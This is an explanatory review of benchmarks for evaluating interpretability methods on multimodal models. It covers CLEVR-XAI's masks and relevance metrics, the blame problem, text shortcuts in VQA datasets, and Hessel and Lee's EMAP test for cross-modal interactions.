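# Benchmarks for testing interpretability methods on multimodal models, and what they can and cannot verify

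## Interpretability methods for multimodal models, and what it takes to test them

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that combines two or more kinds of input, called modalities, to produce one output. The inputs may be images and text, sound and text, or a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. Much of the research on explaining these models concerns vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes two families of VLMs. Contrastive models such as CLIP process the image and the text with separate encoders and suit tasks like image search. Generative models such as LLaVA connect an image encoder to a large language model through a bridging module, and write answers to questions about an image.

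An interpretability method, or explainer, takes a trained model and an input and returns an account of why the model gave its output. That account is hard to check because nobody knows the right explanation of a real model's answer. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed 55 publications on explaining attention-based models and found that the evaluation of explanations in multimodal work was largely non-systematic. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a survey that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics, and attributes the unreliability of many of them to the lack of any external reference. Benchmarks for explainers provide such a reference by ensuring that part of the right explanation is known beforehand.

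### Three kinds of claim

Suppose someone gives a VLM a photograph of a playroom, asks "what colour is the ball?" and gets the answer "red". The ball is red, and it is the largest coloured thing in view. The model may have located the ball and read off its colour. It may have returned the most common colour in the picture without locating the ball. Or it may have ignored the picture and answered "red" because that was the answer to most questions about balls in its training data.

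An explainer can make a claim about inputs: these pixels or words mattered to the answer, those did not. Such a claim usually comes as an attribution map, or heatmap, which gives each pixel, image patch or word a score for its importance. Many explainers compute the scores by intervention. They remove or alter part of the input and record how far the output moves. If $f(x)$ is the model's score for "red" on the input $x$, and $S$ is the set of pixels that make up the ball, then the importance of the ball is

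$$f(x) - f(x \setminus S),$$

where $x \setminus S$ is the same input with the ball removed or altered.

A claim about combination is about how the model used the photograph and the question together. A model that located the ball used the word "ball" to find a region and took the colour from that region, so the effect of the red pixels depended on the word. This dependence is a cross-modal interaction, a contribution to the output that is not the sum of separate contributions from each modality. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, points out that a heatmap over the picture and a separate highlighting of the text cannot show this dependence, even side by side.

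A claim about internal parts assigns a meaning or function to a component of the network, such as that an artificial neuron responds to red things or that certain layers carry colour from the image to the answer. Lin and colleagues survey the methods behind such claims. Linear probing trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to test whether information, such as the colour of a ball, can be read from them. However, a probe may detect colour information that the model never used in answering, whereas causal tracing changes the activations and records what happens to the output. A circuit is a subset of components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. In early 2025, Lin and colleagues still considered extracting circuits from large multimodal models an open problem.

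Suppose that a heatmap for the answer "red" highlights the ball. We would expect this from a model that located the ball, but also from one that counts colours, because the ball holds most of the red pixels. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built a colour-counting network by setting its weights by hand. It detects a few fixed colours, counts the pixels of each and outputs the most common. This network cannot recognise a ball, yet a correct heatmap for it would cover the ball. The heatmap would also cover patches of other colours, because they count against the answer.

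An explainer can highlight a ball in a picture even if the model ignored the picture. Agarwal describes a hypothetical diagnostic model that reads a chest X-ray together with clinical notes. A heatmap marks the hazy part of the lung, a text explainer marks the word "cough", and both look sensible to a clinician. The model may have combined the two or relied on "cough" alone, and the maps are consistent with both possibilities. Many explainers display attention weights, which control how a network passes information between parts of its input, but an image region can have a high weight even when masking it doesn't change the answer.

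Changes to the scene would tell the three playroom models apart. If the ball were blue, only the model that ignores the picture would still answer "red". If the ball stayed red but a large green sofa were placed behind it, the colour-counting model would switch to "green". Such edits are awkward on a real photograph because filling the gap left by a removed feature can leave artefacts or produce an image unlike anything in the training data, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note. With a computer-generated scene, the experimenter can render the picture again with the change made, which is the main attraction of synthetic data for testing explainers.

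### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a person. A heatmap that highlights the ball is plausible for all three models, since a person would look there too. For the colour-counting model, it is even roughly faithful as a claim about which inputs the model uses. But the heatmap doesn't show how the model combines those inputs, so a viewer can't infer from it that the model found the ball.

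Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation of a model is correct, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. People can judge whether the explanation resembles human reasoning, but the model may work differently. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre. If the cancer centre stamps a small timestamp on its images, the model may learn to rely on the timestamp. A heatmap highlighting the tumour would then look right to a radiologist but misrepresent what the model used.

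An explanation's usefulness also doesn't show that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, even though the highlights would not reflect its computation.

Written explanations raise the same problem, and here the evidence comes from real systems. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about images without providing the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details of the missing images more than 60% of the time, and these descriptions read like the ones they write about real images. An explanation such as "the ball by the window is red" is therefore weak evidence that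 the model used any part of the image.

Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they assess it through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. For this reason, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explainer will be strictly faithful everywhere, because explanations simplify and so lose information. They ask instead how faithful an explainer is for a given model, task or region of inputs.

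### Synergy, redundancy and shortcuts

Whether a model needs both modalities depends on how the information is spread between them. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) divides what two modalities reveal about an answer into information unique to one of them, redundancy, which is information that either supplies alone, and synergy, which is information that appears only when both are present. In a room full of coloured toys, answering "what colour is the ball?" depends largely on synergy, because the picture shows the colours but only the question identifies the object. If a caption is added that reads "Anna with her red ball", the colour becomes redundant. These quantities can describe either a dataset or a model's predictions, and the two can differ, for example when a model uses little of the synergy in its training data.

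Redundancy also makes the removal formula understate importance. If only the ball is removed from the picture, the model can still answer "red" from the caption, and if only the caption is removed, it can answer from the ball. Each removal barely changes the score, so both get low importance scores. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to tests that delete features one after another, using the example of a logical OR, where either of two active inputs is enough. The objection applies equally to any benchmark that derives its correct answers from single removals.

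A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without the reasoning the task is meant to require. It can be in the image, like the timestamp on the X-ray, or in the text, like "balls are usually red." Text shortcuts are widespread in the question sets developers use to evaluate VLMs. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, which has questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which has questions that call for expert knowledge. It attributes this to wording or answer options that give the answer away, and to general knowledge that makes the picture unnecessary. Asadi and colleagues found that four frontier models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks without the images. They also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed every frontier multimodal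 model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Other question sets give very different results. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, tested six open-weight models on questions drawn from 21 existing benchmarks. The models answered 40–69% correctly with the image and only 5–9% without it. Different models and questions probably explain much of the gap between studies, but the prompt also matters. Asadi and colleagues saw accuracy fall when they told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess, and *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) found that models which refuse to answer without visual input often comply after a slight change of prompt. A low score without the image can therefore reflect caution. A high score shows that the text was enough to answer the questions, but not whether the model uses the image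 when it has one.

This means that someone testing an explainer can't infer the correct explanation from a correct answer. If a heatmap gives the ball no importance, the explainer may have failed, or the model may have answered from the wording of the question, in which case the heatmap is accurate. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) calls this the blame problem. Ordinary training does little to remove it. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), a model that ignores the image can minimise the standard training loss almost as well as one that uses it.

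### Four meanings of ground truth

Researchers score explanations against a ground truth, a right answer known by construction or supplied by people. They use "ground truth" to mean four different things, which support different claims.

| Ground truth | In the red-ball case | Claims it can bear on |
|---|---|---|
| Where the evidence lies in the data | The outline of the ball | Inputs, provided the model used that evidence |
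| The rule that generated the labels | "Give the colour of the object that the question names" | Inputs and combination, provided the model learned the rule |
| What people judge to be a good explanation | Viewers agree that the ball should light up | None of the three directly; it measures plausibility |
| The known behaviour of a test model | A network built to count colours | Inputs, combination or internal parts, as far as the design fixes them |

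Drawn or rendered scenes come with the exact location of the evidence, so CLEVR-XAI can compare heatmaps with the objects that a question asks about. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) strengthens this method by placing six kinds of geometric shape on busy backgrounds drawn from the same distribution for every shape. The background then carries no information about the class, so the benchmark counts any importance placed there as an error. A model might still use only part of a shape, such as the corners of a square. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images with planted evidence both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so a perfectly faithful heatmap would have been penalised for assigning no importance to the centre.

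Knowing the rule behind the labels has the same weakness, unless a model can succeed only by using that rule. To ensure this, Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original pictures predicted the label. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark, to the pictures in one class. A model that scores far above 50% must be using the artefact. Of 100 models trained this way, 70 exceeded 95% test accuracy. A sound heatmap should place nearly all its importance in the region that the artefact can occupy, but none of the five explainers did so consistently. The best, SHAP, placed an average of 69% there when the region covered 40% of the image; random scores would have placed about 40%. The experiment used only images, but the same principle applies to models that combine modalities. If only the two modalities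 together predict the label, a model that succeeds must have used both.

Some benchmarks rely on annotators to mark what they consider relevant. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) had people sharpen the parts of a blurred image that they needed to answer a question. The regions people chose did not match the attention maps of models at the time. This comparison cannot show whether the maps misrepresented the models or the models relied on other regions.

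With a test model, such as Zhang and colleagues' colour counter, the known answer lies in the model itself, so the blame problem largely disappears. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) instead disconnects parts of the input so that certain image regions cannot influence the output. Only a test model can supply a ground truth for claims about internal parts, and its builder must have fixed those parts, for example by setting the weights by hand. Training a network to behave in a certain way leaves its internals unknown. Zhang and colleagues treat their test as a sanity check, since an explainer that fails on the hand-built network cannot be faithful for every model of that class, but one that passes may still fail on another model.

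## CLEVR-XAI: heatmaps checked against the objects a question asks about

CLEVR-XAI is a benchmark for heatmaps in visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about a picture. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) introduced it in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. A computer generates the scenes, so for a question like "what colour is the ball?", Arras and colleagues know exactly which pixels show the ball. A heatmap scores well if most of its importance falls on those pixels. The ground truth is the location of the evidence in the picture, and most doubts about the benchmark concern whether that location shows what the network used.

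### Scenes, programs and masks

The scenes and questions are generated in the same way as those of *CLEVR*, which Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) designed to test visual reasoning without the biases of earlier question sets. A scene has 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface. Each object is a large or small cube, sphere or cylinder, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colours. The generator draws these attributes and the objects' positions at random, stores them in a structured description called a scene graph, and renders the picture from it.

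Every question is a small program that runs on the scene graph. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the program takes all the objects, keeps the small ones, then the cyan ones, then the spheres, checks that exactly one object is left and returns its material. The generator rejects the question if the scene contains two tiny cyan spheres. It also balances the answers within each family of questions, so that the wording reveals little about the answer. A network that Johnson and colleagues trained on the questions alone did no better than chance on attributes, at about 12.5% for colour and 50% for material. A network that answers such questions reliably must therefore use the picture rather than the text shortcuts common in other question sets.

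For CLEVR-XAI, Arras and colleagues generated 10,000 new scenes. They rendered each scene a second time with the lights off and a unique flat colour on every object to get pixel-accurate outlines. They also wrote 39,761 simple questions, each about one attribute of one object. Each simple question has two masks. *Single Object* covers the object the question is about, and *All Objects* covers everything except the background. At the network's resolution of 128×128 pixels, the object in the first mask fills 428 pixels on average, or 2.6% of the image, and all the objects together fill about 16%.

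Another 100,000 questions are complex. They involve spatial relations, comparisons, counting and "and/or" conditions, and their programs have up to 24 steps. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique way to decide which objects are relevant to such a question, so they build several masks from the sets of objects that the program produces as it computes the answer.

One question in the project's repository, *CLEVR-XAI*, is "Is there any other thing that has the same size as the shiny sphere?" Suppose the shiny sphere is small and brown, as in a scene that Arras and colleagues work through. The program selects the shiny objects, then the spheres among them, and checks that one is left. It then collects the other objects of the same size and returns "yes" if there are any. The masks differ in which of these steps they use.

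| Mask | How it is built | Objects in this scene | Average share of the picture, all complex questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | Objects that the program must single out | The small brown sphere | 5% |
| Unique First-non-empty | Unique, plus the last non-empty set of objects before the answer | Also the grey cube, the small purple cylinder and the cyan cube | 6% |
| Union | Every set that any step returns, apart from the full scene at the start | Also a large purple cylinder, because it is shiny | 12% |
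| All Objects | The whole scene without the background | Everything | 16% |

None of these masks exactly matches what a network needs to answer "yes", which is the sphere and one other small object. *Unique* leaves out the second object, *Unique First-non-empty* includes three where one would be enough, and *Union* adds a cylinder that only needs to be ruled out. Some programs never single out an object, so the *Unique* mask exists for 89,873 of the 100,000 questions.

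### Scoring a heatmap against a mask

Let $R_p$ be the importance, or relevance, that a heatmap gives to pixel $p$, with no negative values, and let $G$ be the set of pixels in the mask. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all relevance that falls inside the mask:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}.$$

Relevance rank accuracy ignores the size of the values and uses only their order. If the mask has $K$ pixels and $T_K$ is the set of the $K$ pixels with the highest relevance, then

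$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|T_K \cap G|}{K}.$$

Suppose a ball fills four pixels of a 16-pixel picture. Heatmap A gives the ball's pixels the values 9, 4, 1 and 1, gives two background pixels 3 and 2, and gives the rest zero. Its mass accuracy is 15/20, or 0.75. Two of the four highest values (9, 4, 3 and 2) are on the ball, so its rank accuracy is 0.5. Heatmap B is identical except that the background pixel with the value 3 now has 33. Mass accuracy drops to 15/50, or 0.30, while rank accuracy stays at 0.5. A few extreme values can greatly lower mass accuracy, and Arras and colleagues find that it varies more from question to question than rank accuracy does.

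*A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) identifies mass accuracy with the "attribution localization" score of Kohlbrenner and colleagues. Older tests used measures from object detection, which require dividing the heatmap into a highlighted region $P$ and the rest. Intersection over union (IoU) is $|P \cap G| / |P \cup G|$, and the Dice score is $2|P \cap G| / (|P| + |G|)$. Zhang and colleagues scored heatmaps on their hand-built networks with the F1-score, which equals Dice when both regions are binary. The pointing game only checks whether the single most relevant pixel lies inside the object.

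| Measure | Heatmap A | Heatmap B |
|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| IoU, keeping pixels above 20% of the maximum | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Dice, same cut-off | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Pointing game | hit | miss |

The 20% cut-off comes from a well-known evaluation that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes. After applying the cut-off, the evaluators drew a box around the largest connected region and counted a success if that box's IoU with the object's box was at least 0.5.

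Arras and colleagues object to IoU because it rewards a heatmap for covering the whole object, even though a network may need only part of it. Mass accuracy avoids this problem because a heatmap with all its relevance on one edge of the ball scores 1. Rank accuracy avoids it less well than they suggest. Since $K$ is the size of the mask, rank accuracy equals the Dice score between the mask and the heatmap's $K$ highest-ranked pixels, and a perfect score requires every pixel of the ball to outrank every pixel outside it.

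The CLEVR-XAI paper criticises the pointing game because objects in ordinary photographs tend to be in the middle, so always pointing at the centre does well. In *READ*, a 2026 paper on explaining video models, a control map that highlights the centre of the frame regardless of the model or the input achieved substantial scores on overlap and mass measures as well as pointing. CLEVR-XAI scatters its objects at random, which should make a central guess much less useful.

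### The explainers and their results

Arras and colleagues compared ten explanation methods. The simplest is the gradient $\partial f / \partial x_i$, which measures how the score $f$ of the network's answer responds to a tiny change in the input value $x_i$. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Guided Backprop and Deconvnet send a modified gradient back through the network and discard negative values.

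Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline picture $x'$ that should contain no information, such as a black one, and moves in small steps to the real picture $x$. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the pixel's difference from the baseline:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) passes the answer's score backward through the network layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Versions of LRP use different rules for this division, and applying one of these rules to every layer is also known as Excitation Backprop. Grad-CAM uses the output of the last convolutional layer, which has one coarse grid per feature. It weights each grid by the feature's average gradient, adds the weighted grids and enlarges the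 result to the size of the picture.

The network being explained was a Relation Network, which processes the picture with four convolutional layers and the question with a recurrent network, then processes pairs of image positions together with the question. It correctly answered 93.3% of CLEVR's test questions and 98.2% of the simple CLEVR-XAI questions. The table gives mean scores over correct answers. For complex questions, Arras and colleagues also excluded counting questions, on which the network was less accurate, and questions whose correct answer was that no such object exists. The last row gives the score for random relevance, calculated from the mask sizes.

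| Explainer | Simple, named object: mass | Simple, named object: rank | Simple, all objects: mass | Complex, Unique mask: mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
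| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Random relevance | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The survey of deep visual modelling warns that an explainer that favours foreground objects will score well on localisation regardless of what the model does. CLEVR-XAI addresses this problem well, because a heatmap that ignored the question and spread its relevance evenly over all the objects would put only about 16% of it on the named object. LRP put 85% there. Information about which object the question named can reach the heatmap only through the network, so the network must have treated that object differently from the others, and LRP must have detected the difference. This is harder to show with ordinary image classification, where each image has one object that matters and heatmaps for different classes often look alike.

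The gaps between explainers are harder to interpret, partly because they depend on the size of the object. When the named object covered at least 1,000 pixels, the plain gradient's score rose from 0.49 to 0.82, slightly above Integrated Gradients at 0.80 but still below LRP at 0.91. So the gradient's poor average reflects low scores on small objects more than a general failure to find the right object.

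Grad-CAM is an extreme case of the same thing. Four convolutional layers that each roughly halve the resolution reduce a 128×128 picture to a 7×7 grid, so each cell covers more than 300 pixels, while a small object fills 189 on average. Even if Grad-CAM highlights the right cell, much of the relevance must fall outside the object. Arras and colleagues attribute its low score of 0.09 to the averaging of gradients, which dilutes the information. Under either explanation, the score doesn't show that Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong object. On large objects, its rank accuracy was 0.55, about the same as the gradient's.

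### Whether the network used the named object

A network can answer correctly without using the named object, which is why *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) urges caution with synthetic ground truth. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on an earlier dataset with supposedly known explanations could reach high accuracy from either the foreground or the background alone, so there was no single correct heatmap.

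Several features of CLEVR-XAI are meant to prevent this. Every scene has the same grey background. Objects stand close together and often overlap, so the network can't easily recognise a shape from the empty space around it. Arras and colleagues also score heatmaps only for questions the network answered correctly. They show why with a question about a yellow rubber ball, which the network answered with "brown". All the heatmaps highlighted a small brown cylinder instead of the ball and scored 0.0, even though they were probably right as explanations of the answer "brown".

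A network can also answer correctly using the wrong object. On a material question it would still be right about half the time, since there are only two materials. But it would be wrong just as often, and this network made few mistakes on simple questions, so correct answers based on the wrong object can't be common.

Evidence next to the object is a more serious difficulty. The masks exclude shadows, and Arras and colleagues concede that the network could use a shadow to identify a shape, a drawback they accepted in exchange for realistic lighting. Size raises a similar problem that they don't discuss. Small objects in the benchmark cover between 40 and 548 pixels and large ones between 125 and 2,040, depending on their distance and overlap with other objects. Because these ranges overlap, pixel count alone doesn't always show whether an object is large, and a network might well use the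 object's position or compare it with its neighbours. An explanation method that faithfully highlighted this evidence outside the mask would score lower.

Arras and colleagues respond by tuning and scoring the explainers again on colour questions alone. An object's colour is visible only on the object, so the mask ought to be right for these questions. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87 on colour questions, against 0.85 on all simple questions, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.70 against 0.71. They conclude that the network focuses mainly on the named object, whatever attribute the question is about.

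This reasoning is partly circular. Colour is on the object regardless of which explainer is used, but the claim that the network treats shape and size questions in the same way is inferred from similar scores, which come from the explainers under test. If the network used shadows to recognise shapes but LRP failed to register them, LRP would score just as well on shape questions as on colour questions, and the check would pass. The check still provides some evidence, because explainers that work quite differently gave similar results, but it cannot show whether the 15% of relevance that LRP places elsewhere is an error or correctly marks something the network used.

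A more direct check would be to render the same scene without shadows, or with a neighbouring object moved, and see whether the answer changes. Arras and colleagues deliberately used only unmodified images because altered ones may be unlike those the network saw in training, but a CLEVR scene rendered again with one object moved would not have that problem.

Other researchers design the model itself so that they know the correct explanation. Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027), in *BEAM*, criticize many benchmarks for relying on "guessed" ground truths, and build image classifiers whose use of each pixel they know exactly. They found that existing explainers highlighted every instance of a concept even when only some instances contributed to the output, a fault directly relevant to scenes with several similar objects. GridVQA-X, a later benchmark, applies the idea of a controlled model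 to visual question answering, using paired models trained to answer in different ways.

### Tuning on the benchmark

For each explainer, Arras and colleagues tried a range of settings and reported the best result on the simple questions. They did this to compare the explainers at their best, and they acknowledge that the normal practice is to tune on a validation set and report results on separate test data. They add that an ideal explainer would have no settings to tune.

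Overfitting is probably not a big problem, because there were many questions and few settings to choose from. With the same settings, the explainers also ranked in much the same order on the complex questions, though those questions were about the same scenes. But the scores are for explainers tuned against the correct masks. Anyone explaining a deployed model has no masks to tune with and will use default or recommended settings, which can score much lower. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with a grey baseline picture and only 0.27 with the black one that its inventors used. SmoothGrad loses at least 0.10 in mass accuracy with the number of samples and noise level that its inventors recommend, which leaves it little better than the plain gradient. LRP also performs very poorly if one of its standard rules is applied throughout the network, although the same rule works well on text.

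The formula for Integrated Gradients suggests why the baseline matters so much. Each pixel's relevance contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$, its difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, the grey surface differs from the baseline everywhere and can collect relevance. The average colour of the scenes is close to that grey, so using it as the baseline makes the factor near zero across the background, regardless of what the network does. Arras and colleagues make the same point about a related method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel value. The 0.97 for Integrated Gradients on the *All Objects* mask is therefore little evidence of how well the method reflects what the network does, because the choice of baseline already suppresses relevance in the background. A photograph of a street or a lung has no single background colour that could be used this way.

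The method of pooling relevance across colour channels also affected the scores, without changing which pixels an explainer ranked highest. A colour picture has three values per pixel, and Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the three relevances into one. Methods that square the values gave the best mass accuracy. Squaring gives the highest values a larger share of the total. In heatmap A above, it raises the mass accuracy from 0.75 to 0.88 but leaves the rank accuracy at 0.5. Grad-CAM produces a single value per location, so it needed no pooling and did not benefit from squaring. It came last on both measures, but by a much smaller margin on rank accuracy, which squaring does not affect.

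These choices matter most for LRP, because its rules can be combined in many ways across the layers. Samek helped develop LRP, and he welcomed its strong results in *Benchmarking neural network explanations*, a news item from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the work. Every explainer had its settings tuned, so this is not evidence of unfair treatment. But a method's developers are likely to know which of its versions are worth trying, and a comparison by outsiders with settings fixed in advance would be stronger evidence. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) goes some way towards this by choosing the layer and formula for each explainer on a validation set, though its choice, too, depends partly on localisation scores.

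### Images only, and a small network

CLEVR-XAI evaluates heatmaps only over the image. Arras and colleagues treat the question as a fixed part of the network and assign no relevance to its words. A heatmap can therefore match the mask for "the tiny cyan sphere" perfectly without showing whether the network found the object by its size, colour or shape. The mask changes with the question, so heatmaps can score well across many questions only if they change too. Such scores show indirectly that the network combined the question with the image, but they don't test an explainer's account of how it did so.

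In the best-scoring versions, the pooling step also removes the sign of the relevance, so evidence against an answer counts the same as evidence for it. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) still uses rank accuracy but adds a second measure that scores supporting and opposing evidence separately. It also explicitly defines explanation quality as agreement with an annotated region, which is a narrower claim than faithfulness.

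The results date from 2020 and concern one small network, with 24 filters in each convolutional layer and a vocabulary of 80 words. Arras and colleagues chose it for its simplicity, so that an unusual architecture wouldn't obscure the comparison. The network has none of the attention layers that current VLMs depend on, and the LRP rules Arras and colleagues tested don't cover such layers. Earlier work found that LRP and Guided Backprop become insensitive to a network's higher layers, which would make them unfaithful. Arras and colleagues saw no sign of this in their 12-layer network but suggest that it may dominate in much deeper ones.

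The result largely did not carry over when Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, reused the scenes for a different task. Katakam trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CLEVR-XAI pictures without the questions. Because a classifier could get only about 58% of the original labels right this way, the network instead had to decide whether metal or rubber objects dominate the scene, which it did with 91.5% accuracy. On 500 pictures, the explainers placed between 15% and 17% of their relevance on the objects, compared with 15% for random relevance. Integrated Gradients, again with a black baseline, did no better than random.

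The masks alone don't show whether the explainers or the network are at fault. Katakam also deleted pixels in order of relevance, and the network's score fell no faster than when he deleted them at random. This suggests the explainers are at fault, although images with deleted pixels are unnatural. The study is a small workshop paper and its task is no longer visual question answering, but it uses the same scenes in which LRP and Integrated Gradients had placed over 95% of their relevance on the objects.

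## Synthetic data in which the interaction between modalities is known

Good scores on CLEVR-XAI are only indirect evidence that a network combined the question with the picture. For a more direct test, researchers generate data whose labels follow a rule they choose, so they know how much the right answer depends on both modalities together. The smallest example has one bit per modality. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a chest X-ray shows a hazy patch, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the doctor's notes mention a cough. Under the rule AND, the label is 1 only if both bits are 1. Under XOR ("exclusive or"), the label is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. XOR is medically unrealistic, but designers like it because neither bit alone gives any information about the label.

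### Additive models

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model $f$ additive if its output splits into one part for each modality:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2).$$

If no choice of $g_1$ and $g_2$ makes this true, the model contains a cross-modal interaction. An additive model amounts to two single-modality models whose scores are added at the end. Changing the X-ray moves its output by the same amount whatever the notes say. With two bits, a model is therefore additive exactly when

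$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0.$$

The left-hand side is 1 for AND and −2 for XOR, so neither is additive.

### EMAP and the interactions it can miss

Hessel and Lee's diagnostic, empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), replaces a trained model's outputs with those of the closest additive model. It needs the model's output for every combination of the $N$ texts and $N$ images in an evaluation set, including pairs that don't belong together. The projected output for text $t_i$ and image $v_i$ is then

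$$\hat f(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k).$$

The first term is the average output for this text over all images, and the second is the average for this image over all texts. Both include the overall average, so the last term subtracts it once. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive function comes closer to $f$ in squared error over these pairs. They then compare the model's accuracy with that of its projection.

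If a model computes XOR perfectly, every average is 0.5, so the projection is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 for every input. For a model that computes AND perfectly, the average output is 0 when a given bit is 0 and 0.5 when it is 1, and the overall average is 0.25.

| $x_1, x_2$ | XOR | XOR projected | AND | AND projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
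| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

The projection of XOR cannot separate the two labels, so accuracy falls from 100% to chance. The projection of AND still classifies all four cases correctly with a threshold of 0.5, even though AND is not additive. Unchanged accuracy therefore shows that the model can get these labels right without its interactions, but it may still have them.

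This happens with half of all two-bit rules. Hessel and Lee note that additive scores can correctly classify 14 of the 16, all except XOR and its negation. But only six of the 14 are strictly additive, two because they are constant and four because they copy or negate a single bit. The other eight are AND, OR and their variants, which all contain an interaction that the accuracy comparison misses. The problem becomes less common as rules become more complicated. With three bits per modality, Hessel and Lee sampled over 5 million random logical circuits, and additive scores fitted none of them perfectly. But random circuits are probably more complicated than most rules people use to label data. For example, "both signs must be present" is a natural rule for a diagnosis, and it is an AND.

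Hessel and Lee first tested EMAP on synthetic data that requires an interaction between modalities. They drew pairs of random vectors, labelled each pair by whether its dot product was positive or negative, and turned the two vectors into modalities of 2,000 and 1,000 dimensions. A neural network reached 99.0% accuracy, while its EMAP projection reached 53.8%. A linear model, which is additive, reached at most 52.8%. They also tested LXMERT, a pretrained vision-language model, on two question sets balanced against text shortcuts. Projecting the model lowered its accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. The projections still did much better than always giving the most common answer, which scores 23.4% on VQA 2.0 and 18.1% on GQA.

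The results were very different on seven tasks that nobody had balanced, such as predicting the sentiment of a tweet or the popularity of a Reddit post from its image and text. On six of them, the projection scored at most 0.2 points below the best model. In one sentiment task, a model capable of interactions scored 80.9%, its projection 80.7%, and the linear model 76.1%. Nearly all of the gain over the linear model must therefore have come from something other than interactions, such as better use of each modality separately, although such a gain would normally count as evidence that interactions helped. The projection lost noticeably, by 2.4 points, only on the seventh task, which was to classify how a tweet's image relates to its text.

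Hessel and Lee also report that on the six tasks the model and its projection chose the same label in more than 95% of cases. For AND, the two would always choose the same label, so this check can miss the same interactions. Comparing their scores is more informative, because the remainder $f - \hat f$ is zero everywhere only if the model is additive on these pairs. It is ±0.25 for AND and ±0.5 for XOR.

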